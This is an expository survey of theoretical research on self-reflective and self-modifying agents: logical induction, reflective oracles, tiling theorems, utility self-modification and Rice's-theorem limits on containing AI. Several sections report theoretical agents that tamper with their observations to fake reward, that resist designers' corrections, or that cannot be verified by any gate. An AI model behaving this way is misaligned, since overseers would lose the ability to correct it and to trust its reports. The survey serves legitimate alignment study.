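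Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), shows that some reflective oracle is limit-computable, which means that a program can approximate it by producing an endless series of estimates that converge to its answer probabilities. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) compares such a program to an "anytime algorithm", which a user can stop at any moment for a preliminary answer. The user generally cannot tell how accurate that answer is, whereas a program for π can deliver a thousand correct digits on request.

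The thesis also shows that a reflective oracle cannot be used as a halting oracle, even though it answers questions about what programs output. Its random answers at the threshold remove too much information.

### Probabilities about one's own probabilities

The self-prediction paradox has an older relative in logic. Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that a language able to express arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. In the form that *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* (2026) gives, no arithmetical formula $\mathrm{True}(x)$ satisfies

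$$\mathrm{True}(\ulcorner\varphi\urcorner) \text{ holds} \iff \varphi \text{ holds}$$

for every sentence $\varphi$, where $\ulcorner\varphi\urcorner$ is the sentence's code number. If such a formula existed, Gödel's method would produce a sentence equivalent to "this sentence is not true", which would be true exactly when it was not. Provability, which arithmetic can define, escapes this result because some true sentences have no proof.

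One standard response to the paradoxes is to define truth for one language in a second, richer language. Another is to let some sentences be neither true nor false. An excerpt in MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) objects that this second approach leaves many properties of practical interest undefined, along with the paradoxes. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proposed using probabilities instead.

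Let $P$ be a system's probability function, and let the system's language include a symbol for $P$. Requiring the system to be certain of its own probabilities leads back to paradox, even though the requirement seems natural. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) considers a sentence equivalent to "this sentence does not have probability 1". A modest set of probability axioms becomes inconsistent if we add the rule that whenever the system is certain of something, it is certain that it is certain.

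Christiano and his co-authors therefore require self-knowledge only up to an arbitrarily small error. For every sentence $\varphi$ and all fractions $a$ and $b$,

$$a < P(\varphi) < b \;\implies\; P\big(a < P(\ulcorner\varphi\urcorner) < b\big) = 1.$$

If the probability that the system assigns to $\varphi$ lies strictly inside an interval, the system is certain of that fact. Yudkowsky's post *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* illustrates this with the sentence $W$, "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%". If $P(W)$ were below 0.3, the system would be certain of this and hence of $W$, so $P(W)$ would be 1. If $P(W)$ were above 0.3, the system would be certain that $W$ is false, so $P(W)$ would be 0. Both cases are contradictory, so $P(W)$ is exactly 0.3. The system is certain that $P(W)$ lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001, but it gives only a 30 percent chance that $P(W)$ is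 below 0.3.

This avoids a conflict with Tarski's theorem because $P$ does not define truth. Someone outside the system can see that $P(W)$ is 0.3, which makes $W$ false, yet the system gives $W$ a probability of 30 percent. Using probabilities is not enough by itself to avoid the conflict. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) examines a framework in which probabilities must agree with every truth of arithmetic. No arithmetical formula can define such a probability function, because "has probability 1" would then define arithmetical truth. The system must therefore remain uncertain about some sentences that are in fact true or false.

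The existence proof again uses Kakutani's theorem and provides no way to compute $P$. The system also cannot assign probability 1 to its own reflection principle stated for all sentences, because that would lead to a contradiction. Yudkowsky wrote that the result did not yet resolve the Löbian obstacle, and that doing so would require a computable version and a worked example of a self-modifying agent.

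A commenter on the post found that the principle also permits bad decisions. Let $G$ be the sentence "$G$ has a probability below 0.1", so that $P(G) = 0.1$. Action A yields 10 if $G$ is false and 0 if $G$ is true, while action B always yields 5. A has an expected value of 9, so the agent should choose it. But the principle allows the agent to be almost certain that it will choose B, and to believe that if it did choose A, $G$ would probably be true. The agent then values A at less than 5 and chooses B, as it predicted. Another commenter explained that the principle hardly restricts an agent's beliefs about what would follow from an action it will not take. The agents in *Reflective Oracles* instead put each action into a model of the environment and compare the results.

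### A market in mathematical statements

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that computes probabilities for mathematical statements, including statements about its own probabilities. Ordinary probability theory cannot do this because it assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, this follows from the rules of arithmetic, so a perfectly consistent reasoner must be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. But a real reasoner who hasn't calculated the digit should give a probability of about 10 percent that it is a 7.

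The method works like a stock market. Each statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and the price on day $n$ is the probability the program assigns to the statement that day. A separate process slowly publishes proved theorems. Traders are programs that use the prices to compute what to buy and sell, and their computing time may grow no faster than a polynomial in $n$.

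Suppose the market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day. A trader who buys one share a day will gain 50 cents a day forever once the proof appears. This trader exploits the market, meaning that its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no trader of this kind can exploit. Traders can profit without knowing which statements are true. If the prices of a statement and its negation add up to 80 cents, a trader can buy both shares and make 20 cents, whichever is true.

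The program that sets the prices combines all the traders into one large fund, with a budget for each trader and less money for those later in the list. Each day it looks for prices at which the fund can gain almost nothing, whatever turns out to be true. On day $n$ the permitted gain is at most $2^{-n}$ dollars, so the total gain over all time is

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac18 + \cdots = 1 \text{ dollar}.$$

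If any single trader could exploit the market, so could the fund. Since the fund cannot, no trader can.

Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices always exist, provided that trades change gradually as prices change. This condition also handles self-reference. Consider the statement "the price of this statement on day $n$ is below 80 cents". A trader who switched abruptly from buying below 80 cents to selling at 80 cents or above would leave no stable price. If the switch is gradual, there is a price in between at which the trader neither buys nor sells. The market prices of such statements converge to 80 cents, staying so close that no efficient trader can predict whether the price will be below 80 cents. The program needs only approximate prices, which it can find by trying one set after another, so a logical inductor is computable even though a full reflective oracle is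 not.

Logical inductors can also recognize patterns before they are proved. Suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although no single proof covers every input. Running the program on input $n$ may take centuries, but for every large enough $n$, the inductor gives a high probability by day $n$ to the claim that the output is 0, 1 or 2.

### Trust in later beliefs

The self-trust theorem concerns what a logical inductor expects of its own later probabilities. It applies to any series of statements $\varphi_n$, one for each day, that an efficient program can write out. Fix a probability $p$ and choose a later day for each day $n$. Let $I_n$ be a number that is 0 if the probability of $\varphi_n$ on the later day is at most $p$ and that rises gradually to 1 just above $p$. Then

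$$\mathbb{E}_n[\mathbf{1}(\varphi_n) \cdot I_n] \;\gtrsim\; p \cdot \mathbb{E}_n[I_n].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_n$ is the inductor's expectation on day $n$, and $\mathbf{1}(\varphi_n)$ is 1 if $\varphi_n$ is true and 0 if it is false. The sign $\gtrsim$ means that any amount by which the left side falls below the right shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows.

Suppose $p$ is 0.95, and the inductor now assigns a 10 percent probability to later being more than 95 percent sure of $\varphi_n$. It must then assign a probability of at least about 0.95 × 0.10 = 0.095 to both becoming that sure and $\varphi_n$ being true. Dividing by 0.10 shows that its current probability for $\varphi_n$, conditional on later becoming that sure, is at least about 0.95, even if it now considers $\varphi_n$ unlikely.

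Because $I_n$ rises gradually, the theorem allows an exception for statements such as "on the later day, this statement will have a probability below 0.5". If the later probability is 0.5 or more, the statement is false, so the inductor should not defer to that later belief. A version of the theorem with a sharp cut-off would require it to defer, and would therefore be false.

A consistent agent that relies on proof cannot establish in general that its own theorems are true. A logical inductor learns to trust its own beliefs, though only approximately, from experience of how they develop. It learns to trust formal systems in the same way. For any computable function $f$, it becomes confident by day $n$ that arithmetic has no proof of a contradiction in $f(n)$ symbols or fewer, but it never becomes certain that there is no such proof of any length.

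The theorem covers the same program on a later day, not a successor with different code. A logical inductor also does not choose actions, so designers who want to use the theorem for self-modification still have to connect it to a decision rule. They also have to show that the successor's beliefs deserve the same trust.

### Why a guarantee in the limit has no date

Suppose an engineer needs the self-trust inequality to hold to within 0.01 on day 1,000. The theorem implies only that the shortfall will eventually stay below 0.01, which could happen on day 50 or day 1,000,000. A logical inductor would still be a logical inductor if its prices for the first billion days were replaced with nonsense, because a trader can make only a limited profit from a limited number of bad days, and the definition rules out only unlimited profit.

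Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can calculate, for every statement and margin, a day after which the statement's price will stay within that margin of $1 if the statement has a proof. With such a program, we could search for a proof of a statement and, at the same time, check whether its price is ever outside a margin after the day calculated for that margin. The price of a statement with no proof settles below $1, so we would eventually find it outside a small enough margin. One of the two searches would therefore always succeed, and we could decide for every statement whether it has a proof, which no procedure can do.

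Garrabrant and colleagues write that logical inductors are "not intended for practical use". They compare logical inductors to Ray Solomonoff's theory of ideal prediction, which no computer can run exactly but which contributed ideas to practical machine learning. A developer could similarly take an idea from logical induction and test whether a practical system's probabilities about its own later judgements are accurate. The theorem would make good results less surprising, but the developer would still need the tests as evidence that the system's probabilities are accurate.

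### Agents as part of their environment

AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealized agent, shows what can go wrong when a theory places the agent outside the world it reasons about. As *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) explains, AIXI considers every computable environment, starts from Solomonoff's probabilities, updates them as it observes the world and plans the best actions, but it cannot run on any computer. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) adds that AIXI has no correct hypothesis about a world containing a second AIXI. AIXI considers only environments whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, with estimates that never decrease. Its own behaviour does not meet this condition, so neither does an environment containing another agent that behaves the same way. Proofs that AIXI learns well do not apply in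 such an environment, because they assume that the true environment is among those AIXI considers.

Game theorists call a version of this difficulty the grain of truth problem. Each player's beliefs should give some probability to what the other players will actually do, even though those players are also reasoning about everyone else. The problem can be solved in a small example where two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma. Each believes that the other will cooperate until some unknown round, or until its opponent defects, and then defect forever. A player who expects the other to start defecting in round 10 does best to start in round 9, which is still a strategy that both players consider possible.

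Wyeth and colleagues use reflective oracles to construct a far larger set with this property. It contains every computable strategy, as well as the best responses to reasonable beliefs about the set itself. For games whose rules the players do not know, they use Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, according to its probability, and acts for a time as if it were true. In any computable game, the chance that each player's strategy is within a given small distance of the best response approaches 1 over time. They also construct an agent that has consistent beliefs about its own future behaviour and can use these beliefs instead of planning every later action.

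All these strategies are limit-computable, so a program can approximate them as closely as one likes, given enough time. There is generally no way to determine how close the program has come, however. These agents keep the same policy throughout, whereas an agent that can rewrite itself has to predict what a successor with a different policy would do.

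## Utility maximisers that can rewrite their goals

An agent that can rewrite its own code can usually rewrite its goal too. In *The basic AI drives*, Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that almost all such agents would leave the goal alone. An agent judges each action by its present goal, and a version of itself with a different goal would usually do less to achieve the present one. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk about the paper, gives the example of an agent that loves books. If an arsonist persuaded it to adopt the goal of burning books, it would then act against its present goal.

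Omohundro allows for a few exceptions. If a utility function takes up a lot of memory, an agent may delete parts it never expects to need. An agent may also change a utility function that refers to its own stored copy, for example one that rewards every moment in which that copy is set to zero. Finally, an agent may gain from a commitment that others can see. If it visibly gives itself a desire for revenge even when revenge leaves it worse off, others may decide not to attack it. Haggstrom (2020) describes a paper he wrote with the economist James Miller and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy on how dealing with other agents complicates Omohundro's argument.

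In 2011 Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring studied idealized agents, modelled on AIXI, that can modify themselves. One of their test cases was the Simpleton Gambit. As LessWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes it, the agent can get a larger reward than any other choice would bring, but only by making itself unable to do anything afterwards except some default action. A utility maximizer accepts the offer, and if it has misjudged the reward, it has permanently lost the ability to choose its actions and gained very little in return.

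In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau also gave their agents a "delusion box", which lets an agent alter its observations before they reach it. A reward-seeking agent sets the box to always report the maximum reward. If it expects an average reward of $r$ without the box, on a scale from 0 to 1, it starts using the box at the latest when its probability that the box exists passes $1/(2-r)$, which is two thirds for $r = 0.5$. Its reward is then safe unless something changes its code, and under simplified conditions the best reward-seeking agent behaves exactly like one whose only goal is to survive. An agent that seeks knowledge avoids constant use of the box, because observations it has made up teach it little.

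### Three ways to value the future

The delusion box changes what an agent observes, but not its goal. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) models agents that can change the goal itself. In the model, each action has one part that affects the world and another that selects the agent's next utility function or policy (the rule that picks an action for every possible history). The agent can make any modification it can name, at any time and without penalty.

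A utility function $u$ gives each step a score between 0 and 1, and a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 makes later steps count for less. Suppose an agent at time $t$ is evaluating an action $a_k$ at step $k$, which may be now or later. Let $h$ be the history before the action and $h'$ the history after the world has responded. Everitt and colleagues compare three formulas for the action's value:

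$$Q^{\text{hedonistic}}(h a_k) = \mathbb{E}\big[u_{k+1}(h') + \gamma V^{\pi}(h')\big]$$

$$Q^{\text{ignorant}}(h a_k) = \mathbb{E}\big[u_t(h') + \gamma V^{\pi}(h')\big]$$

$$Q^{\text{realistic}}(h a_k) = \mathbb{E}\big[u_t(h') + \gamma V^{\pi_{k+1}}(h')\big]$$

Here $V$ is the value of continuing from $h'$ under the policy in the superscript, and each agent calculates it with its own formula. A hedonistic agent scores each result with the utility function it will have after the action. An ignorant agent uses its present utility function, but assumes that it will keep following its present policy $\pi$ whatever changes it makes. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but expects to make its next choice using the policy it has just installed, $\pi_{k+1}$.

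A hypothetical robot works for two steps, with $\gamma = 0.9$. Its utility function gives 0.8 for a step spent sorting letters and 0 for an idle step. The robot sorts letters at step 1, when it also has its only chance to replace its utility function with one that always gives 1. If it keeps its original function, it sorts letters again at step 2. If it installs the new one, it values every action equally, and we assume it then stays idle.

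| Agent | Value of keeping the function | Value of replacing it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.52 | 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 | Replaces it |
| Ignorant | 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.52 | 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.52 | Either |
| Realistic | 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.52 | 0.8 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.8 | Keeps it |

Replacing the original utility function is worth 0.8 when measured by that function, so only the realistic agent calculates both values correctly. Everitt and colleagues prove that each row's result holds in general. For a hedonistic agent, the best possible policy is to switch to a function that always gives 1. Better foresight doesn't help, because a hedonistic agent that correctly predicts its later idleness still gives that idleness a utility of 1. An ignorant agent is indifferent to self-modification, so it may damage itself by accident.

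### What keeps a realistic agent on course

Let $\pi_1$ be the agent's first policy and $\pi_t$ the policy it has at time $t$, after any number of modifications. For a realistic agent, Everitt and colleagues prove that

$$Q_1\big(h\,\pi_t(h)\big) = Q_1\big(h\,\pi_1(h)\big)$$

for every history $h$ that the agent's own choices can lead to. The subscript on $Q_1$ means that the original utility function does the scoring. By that measure, the action the current version takes is worth exactly as much as the action the first version would have taken. The theorem requires that:

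- the first policy is exactly optimal by the realistic formula;
- the agent knows how each modification would change its later behaviour;
- neither the utility function nor the agent's beliefs about the world depend on modifications, except through the actions that follow from them;
- the agent gives every possible observation a probability above zero.

The proof is by induction. Suppose the current version acts optimally and considers a successor that would act worse than $\pi_1$ after some observation. That observation has a positive probability, so the successor has a lower expected value than $\pi_1$, and an optimal agent doesn't choose it. The next version therefore also acts optimally, and the same argument applies to the version after that.

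The agent can still modify itself in harmless ways, such as installing faster code that makes equally good choices. It may also install a policy that would act badly in situations it never reaches. But the theorem doesn't cover tampering with observations. A realistic chess agent would not replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, because its successor would then stop trying to win. It might still alter the chess program to report false wins if its utility function depends on those reports.

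Like a Gödel machine, a realistic agent tends to preserve a designer's mistake. If the designers should have made the letter-sorting robot check for stolen mail as well, it would resist the correction, because checking would leave it sorting fewer letters. If the designers meant the utility function to change as the agent learned what people want, the agent would rather stop learning and keep its current utility function. Everitt and colleagues add that it may also remove any routine that makes it try apparently inferior actions to learn about them.

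### When the agent makes small mistakes

No real agent satisfies the first condition exactly. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) keeps the model but allows the agent to make errors of limited size. The table gives the paper's bounds on how much future value each kind of agent can lose. The numbers are for $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, so the most an agent can gain from any point onward is $1/(1-\gamma) = 10$.

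| Agent | Its mistake | Bound on the loss at step $t$ | With these numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon$-optimizer | Starts with a plan worth up to $\varepsilon$ less than the best | $\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}}, \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$ | 0.01 at step 1, 1.7 at step 50, 10 from step 67 |
| $\varepsilon$-misaligned | Utility function wrong by up to $\varepsilon$ per step | $\frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$ | 0.2 |
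| $\varepsilon$-ignorant | Probabilities wrong by up to $\varepsilon$ | $\frac{2}{1-\gamma} - \frac{2}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}$ | 1.65 |
| Impatient | Discounts the future too heavily | Does not depend on $t$ | See below |

For an impatient agent, the loss depends on the gap between its discount factor and the correct one. An agent that uses 0.9 when it should use 0.99 gives the first seven steps slightly more than half of the total weight. It would therefore choose full reward for seven steps and none afterwards over no reward for seven steps and full reward forever after. With the correct factor and a full reward of 1 per step, the first option is worth about 7 and the second about 93.

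Only the $\varepsilon$-optimizer's loss grows with time. The other agents optimize perfectly for slightly wrong beliefs, goals or discount factors, so no version of them has a reason to install a successor that does worse by those standards. The $\varepsilon$-optimizer can install one because discounting reduces the weight of distant losses. Losing everything from step 67 onward is a loss of 10 when measured at that step, but only $10 \times 0.9^{66}$, or about 0.0096, when measured at step 1. A chain of successors that works for 66 steps and then stops for good is therefore within 0.01 of the best plan. Tětek and colleagues use a chain like this to show that their bound is close to the best possible. The $\varepsilon$-optimizer can also accept a change that ruins it in one case out of a thousand, since the expected loss is again below 0.01.

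Whether this counts as a failure depends on why the agent discounts. If its designers care that little about step 67, they have lost almost nothing. But if they care about step 67 as much as step 1, and added discounting only because planning far ahead takes too much computation, the agent has become useless to them.

A program with fixed code could follow the same plan of working for 66 steps and then stopping, so self-modification alone is not to blame. In their comparison, Tětek and colleagues assume that an agent without self-modification stays within $\varepsilon$ of the best choice at every step, whereas the self-modifying agent must meet this standard only at the start. Checking the first version once, even very accurately, does not show that later versions meet the standard. If the first policy would still be within $\varepsilon$ of the best choice at some later point, switching back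 to it loses at most $\varepsilon$ and may gain a great deal.

These are worst cases, in which agents have unlimited power to modify themselves and nobody corrects them. An agent that knew its own error rate would still make errors when reasoning about its errors. Tětek and colleagues leave open whether such an agent would modify itself less.

### Trust and decisions made in advance

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski and colleagues define one agent as trusting another if, given the opportunity to modify it, the first agent has no preference for doing so. A set of properties tiles if an agent with those properties trusts its own later versions, and so has no motive to remove those properties. The definition also covers people. A designer can trust an AI system by having no wish to change it, and an AI system that trusted its designers would not interfere when they decided to shut it down or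 correct it.

An agent may want to change how it makes decisions even if its goal stays the same. In a puzzle called counterfactual mugging, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid up on heads. An agent that has just seen heads can only lose by paying, so under most decision theories it refuses. Before the toss, being an agent that pays is worth

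$$\tfrac12 \times 100 - \tfrac12 \times 10 = 45 \text{ dollars}$$

on average, and being an agent that refuses is worth nothing. An agent that expects to refuse would therefore want to rewrite itself beforehand. Everitt and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply here, because the world responds to what the agent's code *would* do and not only to what it does.

Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, removes the motive for this rewrite. An updateless agent asks what it would have wanted to commit itself to before it made its observations. It scores each response using its prior, the probabilities it held at the outset. The version now called UDT 1.0 chooses its response to an observation $o$ by

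$$\pi(o) = \arg\max_{a}\; \mathbb{E}_p\big[u \mid \pi(o) = a\big],$$

where $p$ is the prior and "arg max" means the action with the highest value. This agent pays the $10.

Another version, UDT 1.1, chooses its responses to all observations at once. Demski and colleagues give an easy proof that it tiles in a "fair" world, one that rewards agents only for their outward behaviour. For any self-modifying policy, some policy without self-modification behaves the same way, and in a fair world the two are worth the same. But the agent needs little trust in its later self, because it has settled every later decision in advance, which is unrealistic for an agent that has to work out what to do as it goes along.

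UDT 1.0 leaves later decisions open, but an agent that uses it can fail to coordinate its own choices. Suppose an agent chooses between a red and a green button twice, and doesn't remember the first choice when it makes the second. It earns $10 for choosing green both times, $5 for choosing red both times and nothing for choosing one of each. If the agent thinks its other choice has less than a one-in-three chance of being green, it expects to earn more by choosing red, even though two greens would earn the most. Such an agent would have reason to rewrite itself to use UDT 1.1.

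### The tiling theorem for UDT 1.0

Demski and colleagues therefore assume that problems like the two buttons don't arise. They also limit each self-modification to forcing one action in one other situation. Suppose an agent facing observation $o$ could install a patch that makes it take action $b$ when it observes $o'$. They prove in five steps that installing the patch is worth no more than the best action without one.

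1. **Fairness.** Installing the patch is worth the same as only pretending to install it and then taking action $b$ at $o'$ anyway.
2. **Best pair.** This is worth no more than the best combination of an unmodified action at $o$ and any action at $o'$.
3. **Faith in the maximum.** The agent expects to do at least as well if its action at $o'$ is "whichever one belongs to the best combination", without knowing which one that is.
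4. **Coordination.** The agent is certain that this is also the action that looks best at $o'$ by itself.
5. **Knowledge of its own procedure.** The agent is certain that it will choose whatever looks best at $o'$. Assuming this adds nothing to what it already believes, so only its choice at $o$ still matters.

The agent trusts its later decision at $o'$ because of how it will make that decision, so it doesn't need to know what it will do.

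The proof depends on a coherent prior because every step compares expectations under the same probabilities $p$. In steps 3 to 5, some of these expectations are inside others, so $p$ must give sensible probabilities to claims about $p$ itself. Step 3 comes closest to requiring logical omniscience, the ability to know every consequence of one's beliefs. The agent may not know which action is best, but it must estimate that action's value as well as if it did. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. Steps 4 and 5 also require the agent to be certain of the results of calculations it has not carried out.

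A logical inductor does not need omniscience, but its early probabilities can be nonsense. An agent that committed itself based on them would have to stick to choices made in ignorance. Demski and colleagues want the agent to behave as if it had learned from later thinking wherever that is beneficial. Updateless agents can already do this with ordinary evidence. Suppose the coin in the puzzle is biased, and the agent sees some practice tosses first. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after seeing those same tosses, the agent should pay whenever the evidence puts the chance of heads below 10/11. Extending this to evidence from calculation is still an open problem.

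The limit on modifications allows patches that force an action the agent can name, but it leaves out the important case of a smarter successor, whose actions the agent can't foresee. *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)*, an earlier forum post, describes a world that rewards a "hamster dance" the agent only half remembers. Another program has all the steps. If the agent can compute that program's next step, it can copy the step and keep control. If it can't, handing control to the program may be better than any move the agent could choose itself. So even in a fair world, an agent may have good reason to give up its decision rule to a program with more knowledge.

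### Tiling without omniscience

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* (2026) attempts to weaken these assumptions, first by allowing an error of size $\varepsilon$ in step 3. The error does not grow in the rest of the proof, so the agent prefers a patch to its best unmodified action by at most $\varepsilon$. The paper then replaces the omniscient agent with one that learns over many rounds, estimating the value of each combination of actions from the rewards it receives. If the agent's estimates and probabilities meet certain conditions, its average preference for self-modification approaches zero.

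The average can approach zero even if the agent never stops making mistakes. An agent that wrongly prefers a patch in rounds 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on makes seven mistakes in the first million rounds, and its average still goes to zero. One of those patches could do lasting damage. As with logical inductors, there is also no set time by which the average must be small.

The main version of the result also requires that the agent's choice in one situation gives it no evidence about its choice in another. In the paper's example, action A is worth 0.9 and action B 0.8 if the agent later does X, while A is worth 0.2 and B 0.1 if it later does Y. If choosing A is a sign that the agent will do Y and choosing B is a sign that it will do X, the agent expects 0.2 from A and 0.8 from B, so it chooses B even though A is better in both cases.

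Designers can replace this condition with one that the agent can check itself, but the agent may then settle on a policy that isn't the best. They can also require the agent to explore by trying every combination of actions infinitely often, but more and more rarely. The agent can do this without installing any patches because, under the fairness assumption, it can learn a patch's value by taking the actions the patch would produce.

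Exploration causes problems elsewhere, however. *Probabilistic Tiling* needs exploration to make the agent's probabilities meaningful, but the proof fails in rounds when the agent explores, because the agent then doesn't choose the action that looks best. By Everitt and colleagues' argument, a realistic agent may also want to delete its exploration routine. The 2026 result avoids this by treating exploration as a commitment and allowing patches that change only one response. It also assumes that the successor keeps using the same system of probabilities. The paper leaves open the case where the successor has its own system and the agent has to compare two sets of estimates.

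### Goals that nobody has written down

All these theorems assume that the agent uses a utility function to compare its options. Many systems don't, and inventing a utility function for them doesn't help much. Everitt and colleagues point out that, if self-modification is left aside, any policy is optimal for a utility function that gives 1 when the latest action is the one the policy would choose and 0 otherwise. A thermostat maximizes such a function, but it doesn't use the function to compare possible successors, so the theorem on realistic agents gives no reason to expect it to resist a change.

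Omohundro expected capable systems to close this gap themselves. Designers may bury a goal inside a complicated algorithm, but a system that can foresee its own modifications will try to state the goal clearly so that later versions keep serving it. This is plausible for a system that already has one consistent goal. Omohundro also considers an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and so could travel in circles forever. No utility function fits all three preferences. The agent has to give up at least one of them, and the aim of preserving its goals doesn't determine which.

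Writing a goal down can also introduce errors. If a system writes its goal down once, with an error of up to $\varepsilon$ per step, and then optimizes perfectly, Tětek and colleagues' bound for misaligned agents applies, and the loss stays constant. If each successor instead works out the goal from its predecessor's behaviour, the errors can add up. With the numbers used above, ten errors of 0.01 could make the utility function wrong by 0.1 per step, which raises the bound on the loss from 0.2 to 2 out of a possible 10.

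The three formulas can still help sort such systems by how they evaluate a change. A program that rewrites its own instructions without predicting how it will then behave resembles the ignorant agent. A program that can edit the test that scores its next version, and keeps whatever scores highest, resembles the hedonistic agent. A program resembles the realistic agent only if it predicts what the changed version will do and judges that by its present standards. An observer can check for these features without identifying a utility function. The resemblance is a reason to expect similar failures, but the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply, because it requires exact optimization of a known function.

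## What no automatic check on self-improvement can guarantee

An ideal gate would be sound, accepting only changes that improve a system, and complete, accepting all such changes. No program can do this for all programs. The basic reason is a theorem that the logician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953.

### Rice's theorem

Some properties of a program, such as never outputting the word DELETE, depend only on which outputs it gives for which inputs. Having fewer than 100 lines is not such a property. By Rice's theorem, if some programs have a property of this kind and others lack it, no program can correctly determine, for every program it is given, whether that program has the property.

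The proof relies on the halting problem, the task of determining whether a given program will stop on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program solves it in every case. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program ever outputs DELETE. To find out whether program $T$ stops on input $I$, we could write a new program that runs $T$ on $I$, discards the result and then outputs DELETE. The new program outputs DELETE exactly when $T$ stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem.

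A checker can still answer some questions about a program. The reference article *Rice's Theorem* explains that anyone can find out whether a program stops within five steps by running it for five steps, because this is a fact about how the program works and not about its final output. A checker can also confirm some properties when they are present but give no answer when they are absent. For example, it can run a program on more and more inputs, for longer and longer, until the word DELETE appears. If the word never appears, the checker runs forever.

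The theorem also does not make any particular program unpredictable. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, points out that Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Similarly, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops is easy to predict.

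A checker may be unable to prove a true statement about what a particular program does. Suppose a program searches for a contradiction in a formal system $F$ and outputs DELETE if it finds one. If $F$ is consistent, the program never outputs DELETE, but by Gödel's second theorem $F$ cannot prove that it never does. A checker that relies on $F$ therefore cannot settle the question, although one with stronger axioms could.

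### Containment and prediction

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies the halting argument to AI safety. They replace "outputs DELETE" with "harms humans" and conclude that no algorithm can decide, for every program and input, whether running the program will cause harm. To extend this to superintelligence, they assume that a superintelligent machine can simulate any program and that its input, the state of the world, can be arbitrarily complex. They therefore argue that no algorithm can block such a machine in every case where it would do harm and let it act in every other case.

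Alfonseca and colleagues accept that some programs are predictable and that formal verification works for restricted classes, such as programs that schedule trains. They think restricting a machine in this way would make it useless against epidemics or climate change. CSER replies that designers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines, since the problems people want to solve are not arbitrary.

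It may be possible to prove some properties of a machine even if it can run any program. For example, engineers can prove that an operating system stops one program from reading another's memory. The proof is about the operating system's own code, so it holds whatever the programs that users install do. Fox (2024) also disputes the use of Rice's theorem, finding in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that it does not in general settle whether an algorithm can decide if a machine is moral or contained.

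Unpredictability does not by itself make completely safe AI impossible, since a programmer can prove that a chess program will make only legal moves without knowing which ones. Yampolskiy (2019) concludes otherwise in *Unpredictability of AI*. He argues that nobody can predict every action of a system smarter than any person, even if they know its goals, just as Deep Blue's programmers could not foresee its moves. He accepts that people can often still predict the outcome.

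### A candidate that defeats its gate

*The Self-Improvement Problem*, a paper by Brian Moser and four colleagues, applies this kind of reasoning to self-improvement. In its model, the current agent is program number $p$ and a proposed successor is program number $q$. A score $J$ measures how good each program really is, and there may be no way to compute it. The gate $V$ is a program that always stops, with $V(p,q) = 1$ for "accept" and $V(p,q) = 0$ for "reject". A sound and complete gate satisfies

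$$V(p,q) = 1 \iff J(q) > J(p) \quad \text{for all } p \text{ and } q.$$

The first theorem uses a simple score, where $J(p)$ is 1 if program $p$, given the input 0, stops and outputs 1, and 0 otherwise. Even for this score, no gate is both sound and complete.

To prove it, let $V$ be any gate and let $p$ be a program that outputs 0, so that $J(p) = 0$. As with the program Contrary, Kleene's recursion theorem provides a program $q$ that runs the gate on itself and outputs the opposite of the gate's answer:

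$$\varphi_q(0) = 1 - V(p,q).$$

- If the gate accepts $q$, then $q$ outputs 0. It is no better than $p$, so the gate is not sound.
- If the gate rejects $q$, then $q$ outputs 1. It is better than $p$, so the gate is not complete.

The candidate is good if rejected and bad if accepted. Since the gate always stops, it must make one of these two mistakes.

A sound gate has to reject $q$, so a designer who knows that the gate is sound also knows that $q$ is a real improvement. The designer could add an exception to accept $q$, but the amended gate is a new program, and a new candidate defeats it in the same way.

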